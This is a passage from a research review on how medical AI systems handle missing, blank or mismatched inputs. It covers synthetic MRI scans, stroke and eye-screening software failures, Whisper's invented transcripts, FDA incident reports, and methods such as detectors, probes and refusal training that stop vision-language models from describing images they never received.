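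A yearly competition called BraSyn, part of the Brain Tumor Segmentation challenge (BraTS), does test that. The BraTS *Missing MRI* page offers leading entries as ready-made software that generates the fourth scan from any three. *Multi-modal Contrastive Learning for Tumor-specific Missing Modality Synthesis* (2025) explains that the scoring measures structural similarity (SSIM) separately in tumor and healthy tissue, then runs an existing segmentation program on the completed set of scans.

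Pang and colleagues came second in 2024. Their generated scans had an average SSIM of 0.82, and the middle half of patients fell between 0.81 and 0.83. The Dice scores for the enhancing tumor varied far more, with a median of 82.5% but a quarter of patients below 60%. Some of that spread would occur with real scans too. In a separate test, they compared the outlines from real scans with those from generated scans and concluded that the two did not differ significantly. But average agreement for one tumor region was only 78%, with a standard deviation of 30 points, so the outlines must have differed greatly for some patients.

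Radiologists' ratings also differ from the similarity scores. In the GliomaINK study, two radiologists rated generated scans for anatomy, signs of disease and image quality. One case scored better on two similarity measures than the method's average on any task, but the radiologists gave it only 14.5 out of 20, which Bhattacharya and colleagues count as poor. The radiologists sometimes disagreed with each other about a case.

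GliomaINK's segmentation results need more caution. The Dice score for one tumor region was 88.5% with one real scan and two generated ones, and 78.1% with three real scans. Bhattacharya and colleagues suggest that generation may have removed artifacts. A more likely reason is that the generator also received an outline of the tumor. Experts normally draw such outlines while looking at the contrast scan, so the outline can contain some of the information in the scan treated as missing. A hospital without that scan would not have such an outline.

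*Towards Personalized Multi-Modal MRI Synthesis across Heterogeneous Datasets* (2026) had radiologists write reports from real and generated scans. For one patient, a radiologist described a tumor with "ill-defined margins" both from the real scans and from a set in which half were generated. When only one of the six scans was real, the description changed to "relatively well-defined". A blurred margin can mean that the tumor is spreading into the surrounding brain, so this change in wording could matter to a surgeon.

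### Why similarity scores miss small lesions

A common similarity score, the peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), is based on the average squared error across the image:

PSNR = 10 × log₁₀(M² / average squared error)

In the formula for peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), M is the highest possible brightness. A higher PSNR, measured in decibels (dB), means a closer match. Suppose a brain fills 1.4 million voxels (three-dimensional pixels) of one cubic millimeter each, and a generated scan has a squared error of 1 in every voxel. If the generator erases a lesion of 100 voxels, nearly 6 millimeters across, and the squared error in each of those voxels rises to 100, the total error rises from 1,400,000 to 1,409,900, or 0.7%, and the PSNR falls by 0.03 dB.

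This example follows a calculation by Mai, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Safety of Deep Learning-Based Brain MRI Reconstruction*. If the lesion fills a share f of the brain and its error is r times the error elsewhere, the PSNR changes by

10 × log₁₀(1 + f(r − 1))

By comparison, GliomaINK outscored one rival by 0.67 to 6.74 dB on the main test set. A generator could erase a lesion of this size in every patient and still easily outscore its rival. Squared error also penalizes a lesion that is too dark the same as background that is equally too bright, although only the first error hides disease.

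Mai and colleagues reviewed software that speeds up MRI rather than software that replaces a missing sequence, but the same reasoning applies. Only 18 of the 263 studies they examined included both a similarity score and an assessment by readers on the same data. When these studies used scans with labeled disease, the scans usually came from the BraTS collection, whose large, conspicuous tumors are among the hardest lesions to erase without anyone noticing.

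Counting lesions avoids the averaging problem. *Does FLAIR super-resolution erase or hallucinate small white-matter lesions?* (2026) examines software that sharpens FLAIR scans. It defines an erasure rate as the share of lesions detectable on the original scan that disappear after processing, and reports it separately by lesion size so that results for large lesions don't hide the loss of small ones. *sFRC for assessing hallucinations in medical image restoration* (2026) instead compares small patches of the restored and real images at different levels of detail. In that study, the new measure consistently separated invented features from genuine ones, but SSIM didn't.

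Both methods need the real scan for comparison. They can test a generator before a hospital buys it, but they can't check a scan generated for a patient who has no real one.

### Uses and safeguards

The best reason to generate a missing scan is to help other software. A program that requires four scans can then run for a patient who has three. In the GE HealthCare study, adding generated contrast scans generally helped programs distinguish high-grade from low-grade gliomas, and the AUROC did not differ significantly from the AUROC with real contrast scans. This doesn't prove that generated and real scans are equivalent, especially since only 76 of the patients had low-grade tumors. Gkotsis and colleagues conclude that generated scans can't yet replace real ones in clinical practice.

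Software can also use the same information without producing a picture. In *Predicting brain tumour enhancement from non-contrast MRI with artificial intelligence*, Ruffle, Mohinta and colleagues (2026) trained a model on 9,980 examinations to mark where a tumor would probably enhance. On 1,109 other examinations, it correctly identified 91.5% of the patients with enhancing tumors and 74.4% of those without. In a subset of 564 cases, the average of these two rates was 83% for the model and 72% for a panel of radiologists, who weren't given the patients' clinical histories and don't normally do this task.

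Ruffle and colleagues propose using the model to decide who needs a contrast scan. A positive or uncertain prediction would lead to a real scan, so a falsely predicted lesion would result in an unnecessary injection and some extra scanner time, rather than being recorded as a finding. Missed lesions remain a danger, because the model detected more than 90% of lesions of at least 2 cubic centimeters but only about half of the smallest ones.

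Hospitals that show generated scans to doctors need to label them. *Generative adversarial networks-based Image-to-Image translation allows tumor consistency prediction* tested whether two experienced neuroradiologists could recognize generated scans of pituitary tumors. They called only 19% of the generated scans synthetic, along with 17% of the real ones, so they did little better than guessing.

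*Deep learning-based synthetic brain MRI for the assessment of regional atrophy patterns* proposes labeling real T1 scans "rT1" and synthetic ones "sT1", with the source sequence in superscript. The label has to stay with the image, and a mark on the picture itself would be harder to lose than a label in the file name. In the example on the BraTS page, the only visible sign that the scan is synthetic is the word "inferred" in the file name, which anyone can change.

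Another proposed safeguard is an uncertainty map, which highlights the parts of an image where the software's output is uncertain. One way to make one is to generate the scan several times and mark where the versions differ. For the 100 patients with the same abnormality, a good generator would draw the bright spot in about two of every ten versions, and the map would highlight it. But a generator that had not been trained on such lesions might leave the spot out of all ten versions, and the map would show no uncertainty there. Mai and colleagues make the same point about faster MRI, where uncertainty can be low in the place where the software has removed a lesion.

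Ruffle and colleagues tested a model that marks tumors rather than generating scans, and it showed a similar weakness. It outlined the enhancing area poorly or falsely in 260 of the 1,109 test cases, but its uncertainty measure didn't reach the researchers' threshold for high uncertainty in any of them.

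## Reports from systems in clinical use

Clinics and hospitals have used diagnostic AI for years, so there is some evidence of how it handles missing or unreadable inputs in practice. The evidence is strongest for eye screening and stroke scans, where researchers have counted the patients for whom the software gave no answer. There is much less evidence about software that gives an answer despite such inputs.

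### Eye screening that can decline to answer

Diabetes can damage the blood vessels of the retina (diabetic retinopathy), and early treatment can prevent blindness. IDx-DR, which looks for this damage in photographs of the eye, was the first AI system that the FDA authorized to make a diagnosis without a clinician reading the images. *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018) reports a test of IDx-DR on people with diabetes at ten primary care sites.

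A separate algorithm first checks whether the photographs are in focus, properly exposed and show enough of the retina. If they fail, the operator learns within seconds whether the problem is the field of view or the image quality, and can retake them. If the operator still can't get enough good images, the system recommends drops that widen the pupils. About 65% of the participants needed only one round of photographs, but 24% needed the drops. Of the 852 participants whose eyes specialists also graded from more detailed images, 33 (4%) ended up with the result "insufficient image quality."

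Of the 33 people with unusable photographs, 10 (30%) had more than mild disease, compared with 24% of the participants who received an answer. The software detected 173 of the 198 people with disease in the group that received an answer. If everyone with unusable photographs then saw an eye doctor, 183 of all 208 people with disease (88%) would reach one. If the software had instead labeled the unusable photographs normal, only 173 (83%) would. Referring everyone with unusable photographs would also mean an extra visit for the 23 who don't have the disease.

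Some patients referred because the system returned no result would never go, since the referral is for the kind of appointment they tend to miss. Abràmoff and colleagues note that fewer than half of people with diabetes keep to the recommended schedule of eye examinations, which is the reason for screening them in primary care.

Refusals may also be more common among some groups of patients. Cataracts, which cloud the eye's lens, made it harder to get a usable photograph. Of the 73 participants whose results researchers could not analyze, 48% had a cloudy lens or one that nobody could grade, compared with 10% of the other participants. Black participants made up 47% of the 73 and 28% of the others. The paper describes this racial difference as not significant, although a gap that large would rarely arise by chance. But 40 of the 73 had no completed specialist grading, so these percentages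 don't show which patients the software refused.

Google tested a similar system in Thailand. For *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*, Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020) observed and interviewed nurses at eleven clinics and found that conditions there affected both the model's performance and the nurses' work. A later study, *Real time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning*, followed 7,651 patients between December 2018 and March 2020. Of these, 2,412 (31.5%) received a referral because of eye disease, an ungradable image or poor eyesight. The combined figure doesn't show how many people had to see a specialist only because the photograph was unusable. Such a referral can require a day's travel for someone who lives far from an eye hospital, even if their eyes are healthy.

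How a study handles poor photographs also affects how accurate a product appears. *The diagnostic accuracy of AI-assisted diabetic retinopathy screening in primary care* therefore analyzed its results twice, once under real conditions and once without the poor-quality images. In both analyses, the software was good at clearing patients without retinopathy but raised many false alarms.

### Stroke software that returns no result

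In some strokes, a clot blocks a large artery in the brain. Doctors can often remove it, but the longer the delay, the smaller the benefit. Several companies sell software that looks for these blockages on CT scans and alerts the stroke team. By 2023, 99 of the 107 stroke units in England had AI decision support, according to NICE, which advises the National Health Service on treatments and technology. But NICE's committee found only one published study of why such software fails to process scans.

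Other studies give failure rates in passing. The review *How to Improve the Management of Acute Ischemic Stroke* cites a series of 650 scans run through a product called Viz LVO. In *Accuracy of artificial intelligence software for CT angiography in stroke*, Mair, White and colleagues (2023) tested a rival product, e-CTA, on scans from six earlier stroke studies. In *RAPID CTA versus JLK LVO for large vessel occlusion detection*, Ha, Ryu and colleagues (2026) compared two more products at a South Korean hospital.

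| Source | Scans or patients | No result | Main reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Study cited by NICE | 176 | 20 (11%) | Movement, streaks across the image, contrast agent arriving poorly |
| Series cited in *How to Improve the Management of Acute Ischemic Stroke* | 650 | 41 (6%) | Metal, movement, too little contrast, uneven spacing between slices |
| Mair and colleagues | 668 | 123 (18%) | Failed uploads (107 of the 123) |
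| Ha and colleagues | 176 | 0 | None |

The highest and lowest figures are the least typical. The highest comes from Mair and colleagues, who uploaded archived scans by hand in batches of ten. Some scans dated from 2005, and older scans failed more often, so a hospital with current equipment should have fewer failures. The lowest comes from a single Korean hospital with a single scanner, and one of the researchers works for JLK, which makes one of the two products. Clinical experts told NICE that the rate in ordinary practice might be higher than 11%.

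A commenter told NICE that movement and poor contrast are faults of the scan, not the software. That is fair to the manufacturers, but the stroke team still gets no result when the software cannot process a scan. The patients affected may also differ from the rest. In the study by Mair and colleagues, patients whose scans could not be processed were typically ten years older than those whose scans could.

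Excluding scans that the software failed to process also makes its performance look better. On the scans it processed, e-CTA agreed with experts 69% of the time about whether an artery was blocked and on which side. Counting the failures as disagreements lowers this to 57%.

#### When no alert arrives

A failed scan is most dangerous if staff mistake it for a negative one. Viz LVO's device summary, reproduced by Innolitics, describes a server that receives scans from the hospital and sends a notification when it detects a suspected blockage. A doctor who gets no notification can't tell from that alone whether the software found nothing, failed to process the scan or never received it.

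Karamchandani, Helms and colleagues (2022), in *Automated detection of intracranial large vessel occlusions using Viz.ai software*, compared the software with specialist radiologists for 3,851 patients in a US hospital network. Of these patients, 220 (5.7%) had a blockage in one of the arteries of interest. The software detected 172 of the blockages and missed 48. It detected nothing in 3,570 patients, so a patient without a detection had a 1.3% risk of a blockage (48 in 3,570).

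If the software never read a patient's scan, the risk of a blockage is still 5.7% when no alert arrives, assuming that failures are unrelated to blockages. A doctor who treats the missing alert as a negative result underestimates that risk by a factor of about four. Karamchandani and colleagues counted every scan without a detection as negative and do not report how many scans failed to process. They advise doctors to examine the scan carefully even when no alert arrives, especially if the patient's symptoms suggest a blockage.

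The FDA's *Intended Use of Imaging Software for Intracranial Large Vessel Occlusion* (2022), a letter to health care providers, gave similar advice. The agency had information from hospitals that some providers might not understand what the software was for. The software is meant to move suspicious scans up the radiologist's queue, and an unflagged scan may still show a blockage. The letter doesn't discuss processing failures, but the arrangement it describes protects against them too, because a radiologist still reads every scan and a failure only delays the diagnosis.

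Whether staff find out about a failure probably depends on how the scans reach the software. The researchers who uploaded scans to e-CTA by hand saw a reason for each failure on the screen. When a scanner forwards images automatically, there may be nobody watching the screen. None of these studies counted how often staff mistook a failed scan for a negative one.

### Software that answers anyway

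Hospitals also use scores that estimate whether a patient is developing sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection, or is about to deteriorate. Software can calculate these scores before the blood results arrive. When Wong and colleagues tested a widely used sepsis model on hospital records in 2021, its AUROC was 0.63, well below the manufacturer's figures. Missing results may have contributed, but the overall AUROC can't show whether they did. Researchers would have to report accuracy separately for scores calculated with and without the blood results.

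Even with a clear rule for missing inputs, staff can be unsure why a patient is not on a list of high-risk patients. Lu and Nemati's ventilator model leaves out patients without a recent X-ray. If a hospital adopted that rule, a nurse reading the list would need to know which of the absent patients had low scores and which had no score.

#### Speech recognition over silence

Speech recognition provides clearer evidence of software inventing input. Programs that draft medical notes from recorded consultations first transcribe the speech, and consultations contain silences, such as when a doctor listens to a patient's chest. The correct transcript of a silence is empty, but Whisper, OpenAI's widely used speech recognition model, often produces text anyway.

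*How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination* (2026) describes a 2024 study in which Koenecke and colleagues used Whisper to transcribe more than 13,000 clips from AphasiaBank. This is a collection of recordings for the study of aphasia, which impairs speech and language, often after a stroke. About 1% of the transcripts contained whole phrases or sentences that nobody had spoken. Of these, 38%, or roughly 50 clips, were potentially harmful, for example because the invented text described violence or implied a false authority. The rate of invented text was higher in recordings with long pauses, which is a particular concern for patients who struggle to find words.

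Recordings with no speech produce far more invented text. *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (2026) cites a test in which a later version, Whisper large-v3, wrote text for 40% of such recordings. In *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders*, Aparin, Popov and colleagues (2026) measured 87% for the same version on their own test set, and reduced it to 27% by adjusting the model's internal numbers. The two tests probably used different sounds, and recording length also affects the rate, so neither percentage predicts the rate in a consulting room.

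Other speech recognition systems have the same problem as Whisper. In *Whisper-Aware LLM* (2026), four of them produced text for between 25% and 36% of noise recordings that should have produced none. The paper's own system did so for 4.5%. Developers also train new models on Whisper's transcripts, which may lead those models to make the same error.

Much of the invented text consists of polite acknowledgments, applause markers and phrases typical of subtitles. This looks like a prior learned from the training text. *Investigation of Whisper ASR Hallucinations Induced by Non-Speech Audio* (2025) compiled a list of the most frequent inventions so that software can delete them. The list should work well for stray subtitles, though a doctor would probably notice those in a medical note anyway. It would not catch an invented sentence like "no known allergies," because people also say that in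 real consultations.

All these figures come from researchers running the models on collections of recordings. They show that the models invent text, but not how often an invented sentence stays in a patient's record or changes their treatment.

### What incident reports contain

In the United States, manufacturers and hospitals report device problems to an FDA database called MAUDE. The review *From model failure to system harm* cites an analysis of 266 such reports, dated from 2015 to October 2021, about devices that use machine learning. Of these reports, 16% described actual harm.

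Problems with acquiring data were the main cause in 218 of the 266 reports, or 82%. Most of the 218 describe broken machines, so the figure does not show that bad inputs are the greatest danger of medical AI. In 203 of them, the device captured no data, typically because a part had broken, moved unexpectedly or overheated. In the other 15, the device acquired flawed data, such as an image with part of the body cut off or a known lesion barely visible. One model of mammography machine accounted for 184 of all 266 reports.

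In a few reports, a system gave an ordinary-looking result from an input that lacked the necessary evidence. Five people had a heart attack while a home heart monitor showed a normal rhythm. The monitor records only a small part of what a hospital heart tracing covers. It can detect some irregular rhythms but not a heart attack, as its labeling stated. One owner wrote that they put off seeking care because "it said nothing was wrong." The manufacturer blamed the users. The rhythm reading may well have been correct in each case, but people took it as evidence that they weren't having a heart attack, which the recording couldn't provide.

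In another case, a patient died after an ultrasound image showed no signs of a leaking heart valve. The operator had used personal settings instead of the manufacturer's. Nobody could establish how much the resulting delay in treatment affected the outcome.

*A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (Babic, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) searched the same database for 2010 to 2023 and found 943 reports linked to AI devices. Two products, one that identifies microbes and one that measures blood sugar, accounted for 594 of them. Two reports recorded deaths, but in both the family or the manufacturer indicated that the device was not involved. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* counted 489 reports about 36 devices, including 30 injuries and one death.

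The totals differ partly because the research teams had to compile their own lists of AI devices and match them to the reports, since incident databases have no code that marks a device as AI. *Current challenges and the way forwards for regulatory databases of artificial intelligence* reports the lack of such a code, based on a search of several countries' records.

#### Recalls

Recalls are also hard to connect to missing inputs. *From model failure to system harm* reports that 43 of 903 FDA-authorized AI devices (4.8%) had been recalled. *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* found that recalls were more likely for devices without public information about clinical studies. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (2025) found that most recalls involved products without clinical validation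 and came soon after clearance. Testing might have revealed the faults earlier, but an association can't establish that, and neither finding shows how many recalls involved a missing or corrupted input.

One FDA recall notice describes a wrong-patient input in GE HealthCare software for viewing scans, although it doesn't present the software as AI. When a user selects a patient and opens an application such as the three-dimensional viewer, the software may show the previous patient's examination without warning. A clinician who doesn't notice could report on the wrong person's images. An AI program connected in the same way could also receive the wrong images.

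### Why silent failures go unreported

People notice when a device stops working. Newsroom America's *FDA Early Alert* (2026) describes a fault in Philips's Lumify, a portable ultrasound system that connects to a phone or tablet. The app sometimes fails to recognize the scanning probe, and the user must then register it again, which requires an internet connection. Ambulance and aircraft crews without a signal can't scan until they get one. By September 29, 2026, Philips had reported eight serious injuries and four deaths. The fault isn't an AI failure, and reports alone don't prove that it caused the deaths. But the crews knew at once that they had no image, and could connect the delay with the device.

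If a program invents a finding instead of stopping when its input is missing, users may not notice anything to report. Suppose no X-rays arrive for the 1,000 emergency patients in the earlier example, and a program that drafts reports writes "The lungs are clear" for all of them. Nobody has a reason to complain about the reports for the 980 patients without a collapsed lung. If a doctor later finds a collapsed lung in one of the other 20, the error will look like an ordinary missed diagnosis, which can also happen when the program receives the X-ray. Only someone who checks what the program received will discover that the X-ray was missing.

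The reporting rules add to the problem. Manufacturers must report deaths, serious injuries and malfunctions that could cause them, but Babic and colleagues point out that many AI errors don't look like malfunctions. If a program gives a healthy patient an 80% chance of disease, it may still be working properly, since one in five such patients should be healthy. If it gives 100 patients an 80% chance and only 30 have the disease, it is clearly wrong, but a report about a single patient couldn't show that. Doctors who find a product useless may also ignore it without telling the manufacturer.

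Reports often lack the details needed to trace an input. In the study by Babic and colleagues, none of the 943 reports gave the location of the event, about a third lacked its date, and 73% did not indicate whether the person reporting was a health professional.

The number of reports is also a poor guide to risk. A remote patient monitoring platform had only two reports in the database, but in both cases it had failed to send emergency alerts to the intended staff. Nobody was seriously harmed, but another failure like these could seriously harm a patient. The database doesn't record how often hospitals use each product, so researchers can't calculate rates from its counts.

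These analyses, recalls and alerts contain no case of a patient harmed because an AI system in clinical use described an image it had never received. This is weak evidence that no such case has occurred, because the two main analyses of reports end in 2021 and 2023, before the models in the experiments on missing images existed. Some systems designed to draft whole X-ray reports, such as Harrison.ai's, are also still investigational.

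## Tests of methods that detect a missing input or decline to answer

Staff can't report a failure they don't notice, so software has to detect missing and unusable inputs. Researchers have tried detecting these with ordinary code that runs before the model, with a second program that screens questions and answers, and by training the model itself to do it. Nearly all of their tests concern images, so much less is known about detecting a missing laboratory result or note.

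### Checks before the model runs

Before the hospital's software sends the man's X-ray to the report-drafting model, ordinary code can check four things:

1. Has a file arrived for this order?
2. Does the file open, and is it complete?
3. Does its header describe a chest X-ray of this patient, taken after the doctor ordered it?
4. Do the pixels contain a picture?

If the answer to any of these is no, the program can show staff what is wrong instead of calling the model. The first three checks compare recorded facts, so they don't depend on a model's output. They would catch a failed upload, and also an X-ray lost between the archive and the AI program if the code can read the order list. The same approach works for a blood result or a triage note if the program also checks when staff recorded it.

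The fourth check needs some image analysis. *Detect Before You Leap* (Miah, Haque and colleagues, 2026) measures how much the brightness varies across the image, how much that variation differs between small patches, and how evenly the image divides into coarse and fine patterns, since random noise has plenty of both. The check caught nearly every blank image in the paper's test, but all of those images were completely black, which is about the easiest case. A failed exposure that still had a border and a printed side marker would be harder to catch.

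A simple check for black images, written in ordinary code, could prevent many mirages. Ahmed and colleagues tested the open-weight model Qwen2.5-VL-7B with three kinds of invalid image. It answered as if the image were the right one for 74% of black images, 38% of wrong images of the right kind and 24% of images of a different kind, or 45% overall. Stopping every black image would have reduced the overall rate to 20%.

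These checks examine the file but don't test whether the image can answer the question, so they miss valid but irrelevant images. An X-ray of another patient passes if it is labelled with the right patient's name, and so does an X-ray that cuts off the top of the lung. The quality check in IDx-DR, an eye-screening system, goes further by measuring whether the photographs show enough of the retina. This is possible because IDx-DR answers only one question, so its developers knew in advance what the images had to show.

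### Comparing the question with the image

A vision-language model accepts any question, so a check on relevance has to compare each question with the image that came with it. Miah and colleagues do this with CLIP, a publicly available pair of encoders that turn pictures and text into vectors, with similar vectors for a picture and a caption that match. CLIP's image encoder splits the picture into patches and processes them through a series of layers. The method has four steps:

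1. After each layer, compare every patch with the question and average the ten best matches.
2. Average these results over the second half of the layers (the late score), subtract the average for the first half (the gain), and measure the trend across all the layers (the slope).
3. Combine them with c, the similarity between the question and the finished encoding of the whole image:

score = 0.50 × c + 0.25 × late + 0.15 × gain + 0.10 × slope

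4. Send the question to the vision-language model only if the score passes a threshold.

The detector is based on the idea that if an image contains what the question asks about, some of its patches should match the question increasingly well in the later layers. A fuller version adds the check for blank images, an estimate of whether the image is medical, and the vision-language model's own judgment of whether the image fits the question. A classifier trained on 4,000 examples then decides whether to release the answer.

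The benchmark has 19,004 examples from ten collections, five of them medical. Each question appears four times, with its own image, a wrong image from the same collection, an image from a different collection, and a black image. A perfect detector would refuse three-quarters of the examples. Miah and colleagues report a mirage rate, which is the number of invalid images passed as a share of all examples, so it can't exceed 75%. The table converts this rate to a share of the invalid images. It also gives the largest share of valid images that each method could have refused, calculated from its remaining errors.

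| Method | Invalid images passed | Valid images refused, at most |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8, no check | 76% | Not measured |
| GPT-5.4, no check | 97% | Not measured |
| Claude Opus 4.8, told to classify the image first | 15% | 3% |
| GPT-5.4, told to classify the image first | 24% | 2% |
| CLIP score alone | 10% | 36% |
| Full detector with Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | 22% |
| Full detector with GPT-5.4 | 9% | 28% |

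Telling a leading model to classify the image first prevents most of the errors. This doesn't work for weaker models. Llama-3.2-11B still passed 79% of the invalid images. The full detector brought that rate to between 8% and 10% for all 14 models.

For Claude, the full detector hardly changes overall accuracy (88.2%, compared with 87.8% for the instruction alone). It passes fewer invalid images but probably refuses many more valid ones. That is reasonable when three-quarters of the images are invalid, but in a hospital nearly all of them are valid. If 100 of 10,000 X-rays were invalid, then at the rates in the table, the instruction alone would catch 85 of them and refuse up to about 280 valid X-rays. The full detector would catch 92 and refuse up to about 2,200 valid ones. A hospital could adjust the threshold to refuse fewer valid X-rays, but then more invalid ones would pass.

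Miah and colleagues also tried withholding the cases about which the full detector was least confident. Withholding a fifth of cases cut the mirage rate from 24–28% to 13–17%, but only 50–63% of the valid questions still got an answer. The starting mirage rates are about four times those in the detector's main results, so this analysis can't be compared directly with the table.

The method is weakest on chest X-rays. On questions from ReXVQA, the large chest X-ray benchmark, the CLIP score was higher for the right X-ray than for another one only 49.7% of the time, no better than chance. This makes sense because a question such as "Is there a pneumothorax?" fits every chest X-ray equally well. When Miah and colleagues left ReXVQA out of the training data, the full detector accepted about a third of the invalid images paired with its questions. The detector would probably catch a photograph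 of a foot sent in place of a chest X-ray but miss a chest X-ray from another patient.

Tracking the layers may not be necessary either. With the check for blank images in place, plain similarity from a different encoder, SigLIP, separated valid from invalid images slightly better than the CLIP score did (AUROC 0.908 versus 0.880). Even the full detector adds only 0.17 seconds to the 2.7 seconds that the vision-language model takes to answer.

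### Asking again without the image

Asadi and colleagues propose a different check, which is to ask the model the same question with and without the image and to distrust an answer that stays the same. As evidence, they cite a cardiac system from their own group and report that this approach reduced its mirage rate to zero. The system, AshleyLab's *MARCUS* (2026), contains three small vision-language models, for heart tracings, heart ultrasound and cardiac MRI. A coordinating program checks their answers:

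1. It rewords the question three times, sends each version to the model and compares the replies.
2. It sends the question without the image, and flags the answer if the model replies with similar confidence.
3. It calculates a confidence score from how well the reworded versions agree and how much the reply changes without the image. If the score is low, it refuses to answer or adds a warning.

AshleyLab defines a mirage as a plausible but incorrect finding that a model states confidently although the image provides no relevant signal, so the term also covers cases where the model did receive an image. It reports mirage rates of 0% for MARCUS, about 38% for GPT-5 and about 35% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

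A rate of zero is believable when the image never arrived, because the design almost guarantees it. The query meant to include the image is then identical to the query without it, so the replies should match and the program should flag them. But ordinary code that checks for the file would also catch every such case without running the model, which the program has to run at least four times.

Comparing a model's answers with and without an image offers much less protection when the image belongs to another patient. If the model reads another patient's heart tracing, its answer will probably differ from the one it gives without a tracing, and so will appear well grounded. *ECG Mirage* (2026) tested four open-weight models that used hospital records and heart tracings to predict whether patients would deteriorate or need intensive care. In one comparison, MedGemma 1.5 4B did better with the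 patient's own tracing than with none, but no better than with another patient's.

Comparing a model's answers with and without the image can also flag good answers, since an ideal model would answer "no collapsed lung" for all 1,000 emergency patients with or without their X-rays. Comparing probabilities would be better, because the X-ray changes each patient's estimated risk. Asadi and colleagues report that MARCUS kept its diagnostic accuracy, which suggests that it didn't refuse many valid cases. But AshleyLab doesn't report how many valid cases it refused or how many cases the zero result is based on.

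The rewording step may add little, because a model can produce the same made-up finding every time. Miah and colleagues tested a similar check with four rewordings on Qwen2.5-VL-7B, and its AUROC for separating relevant from irrelevant images was only 0.55.

#### Comparing the model's internal numbers

Developers with access to a model's activations can compare those instead of its replies. *Mirage Probes* did this with two open-weight models, Ovis2.5-2B and Qwen3-VL-32B. It labeled a reply as a mirage if the model gave the same answer in similar words without the image, and as grounded if the model instead wrote that it needed an image. It left out the cases in between. It then tested whether probes could predict the label from the activations, on a balanced test set where guessing would be right half the time.

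Linear probes that used activations only from the run with the image were right 57% to 75% of the time, depending on the model and benchmark. Probes that used the difference between activations with and without the image were right 71% to 97% of the time. The highest figures were for VQA-RAD, the radiology benchmark.

The second result is less impressive than it looks because the labels come from comparing the two replies, which favors a probe that compares the same two runs. The probe also needs the second run, which removes the main advantage of looking inside the model. When Ahmed and colleagues turned the released code into a detector, the model still produced mirages for 13% of invalid images. With their own training method, tested in the same way, the figure was 6%, and the model also answered more of the valid questions correctly (51%, compared with 39%).

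*Mirage Probes* also suggests that mirages have two causes. A model may work out the answer from the wording of the question, or it may form something like an internal image when none was provided. If so, removing clues from the wording would prevent only the first kind. The probes worked best on VQA-RAD, whose questions contain few such clues, which supports this explanation. The paper presents it as a hypothesis and didn't test whether altering the activations would stop the mirages.

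A probe can also detect the mismatch itself, unlike those of Hao and Floresca, which predicted only whether a model would answer. Miah and colleagues trained one on Qwen2.5-VL-7B to separate relevant from irrelevant images. Its AUROC was 0.903, compared with 0.825 for the CLIP score on the same examples. This was the best single signal they tested without a check for blank images. But the probe's AUROC fell to 0.813 when they used a layer they hadn't tuned for the purpose. Outside developers also can't build such a probe for closed models like GPT-5.4.

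### Training a model to decline

Ahmed and colleagues changed the model itself. They start from a proof about the usual training loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct answer. On average, the best model that ignores images has a higher loss than the best model that uses them, and the gap is exactly

I(A; V | Q)

This is the information that the image V adds about the answer A once the question Q is known. For the 1,000 emergency patients, the average loss is 0.14 bits without the X-rays and 0.08 bits with them, so learning to use the X-rays during training lowers a model's loss by only about 0.06 bits per patient. If the two answers were equally likely and only the image could show which was correct, using it would lower the loss by one bit.

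The usual training data also contain no examples of invalid images, so Ahmed and colleagues show the model every training question four times: with its own image, a black image, a wrong image of the same kind and an image of a different kind. The correct response in the last three cases is to decline to answer. They call this step support completion. Before this step, they train the layer that passes image information to the language model to tell the right image from wrong ones.

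They applied the method to ten open-weight models, training some more than once from different random starting points, and tested them on all four versions of 1,000 new questions. The share of invalid images that models answered as if they were valid fell from 45–88% to 3–18%. The AI judge that scored the replies tended to count too many as mirages, so the true rates are probably lower. The table gives the results for Qwen2.5-VL-7B, averaged over four training runs.

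| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Mirages with a black image | 74% | 0.4% |
| Mirages with an image of a different kind | 24% | 3.5% |
| Mirages with a wrong image of the same kind | 38% | 24% |
| Valid images refused | 3% | 15% |

Refusals of valid images averaged 15% across the four runs but ranged from 3.5% to 25%, even though the runs used the same method and data. In one run of another model, InternVL3-8B, mirages fell to 3%, but the model refused 44% of the valid images. Developers can adjust this balance afterwards by making the model less likely to begin a refusal. In one Qwen run, this cut refusals of valid images from 29% to 10% but raised mirages from 6% to 10%.

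Results depend heavily on the choice of training examples. When Ahmed and colleagues trained Qwen only on valid and black images, it refused every black image but produced mirages for 92% of wrong images of the same kind, up from 37% before training. A developer who used black images as the only invalid inputs in training and testing would think the problem was solved when it had become worse. Teaching the model to refuse unanswerable questions about valid images didn't help either, leaving the overall rate at 77%. The first stage alone raised Qwen's rate from 45% to 73%, so it isn't what prevents mirages.

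The trained model also refused more valid images as the researchers blurred them, from 29% to 63%, although its training included no poor-quality images. But chest X-rays were again among the hardest cases when the wrong image was of the same kind as the right one.

On Qwen, the best outside detector, which was based on SigLIP, prevented mirages about as well as training did. Mirages remained on 6% of invalid images with either method, while the detector refused 26% of valid images and the trained model refused 29%. The original model answered 55% of the valid questions correctly, compared with 45% for the trained model and 38% with the detector. For models that started with higher mirage rates, training usually did better than the detector when both refused the same share of valid images.

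### Training with look-alike images

In *Do Medical Vision Language Models Actually See?*, Zafar, Murali and colleagues (2026) tried to make Qwen2.5-VL-7B rely more on the image without teaching it to decline. For each training question, they found a very similar image whose recorded answer was different. The model earned 1 point for a correct answer and 0.5 more if its answer changed when the similar image replaced the original. They named the result CORAL and tested it on 400 questions from four medical benchmarks.

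| | Original model | CORAL | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct with the real image | 56.5% | 63.3% | Better |
| Wrong with the real image but right with a scrambled one | 14.0% | 6.0% | Better |
| Advantage of the real image over a scrambled one | 12.8 points | 16.5 points | Could be chance |
| Advantage of the real image over a blank one | 13.0 points | 12.3 points | Could be chance |
| Same answer after scrambling the image | 51.8% | 69.8% | Worse |
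| Correct with no image | 34.5% | 50.8% | Higher |

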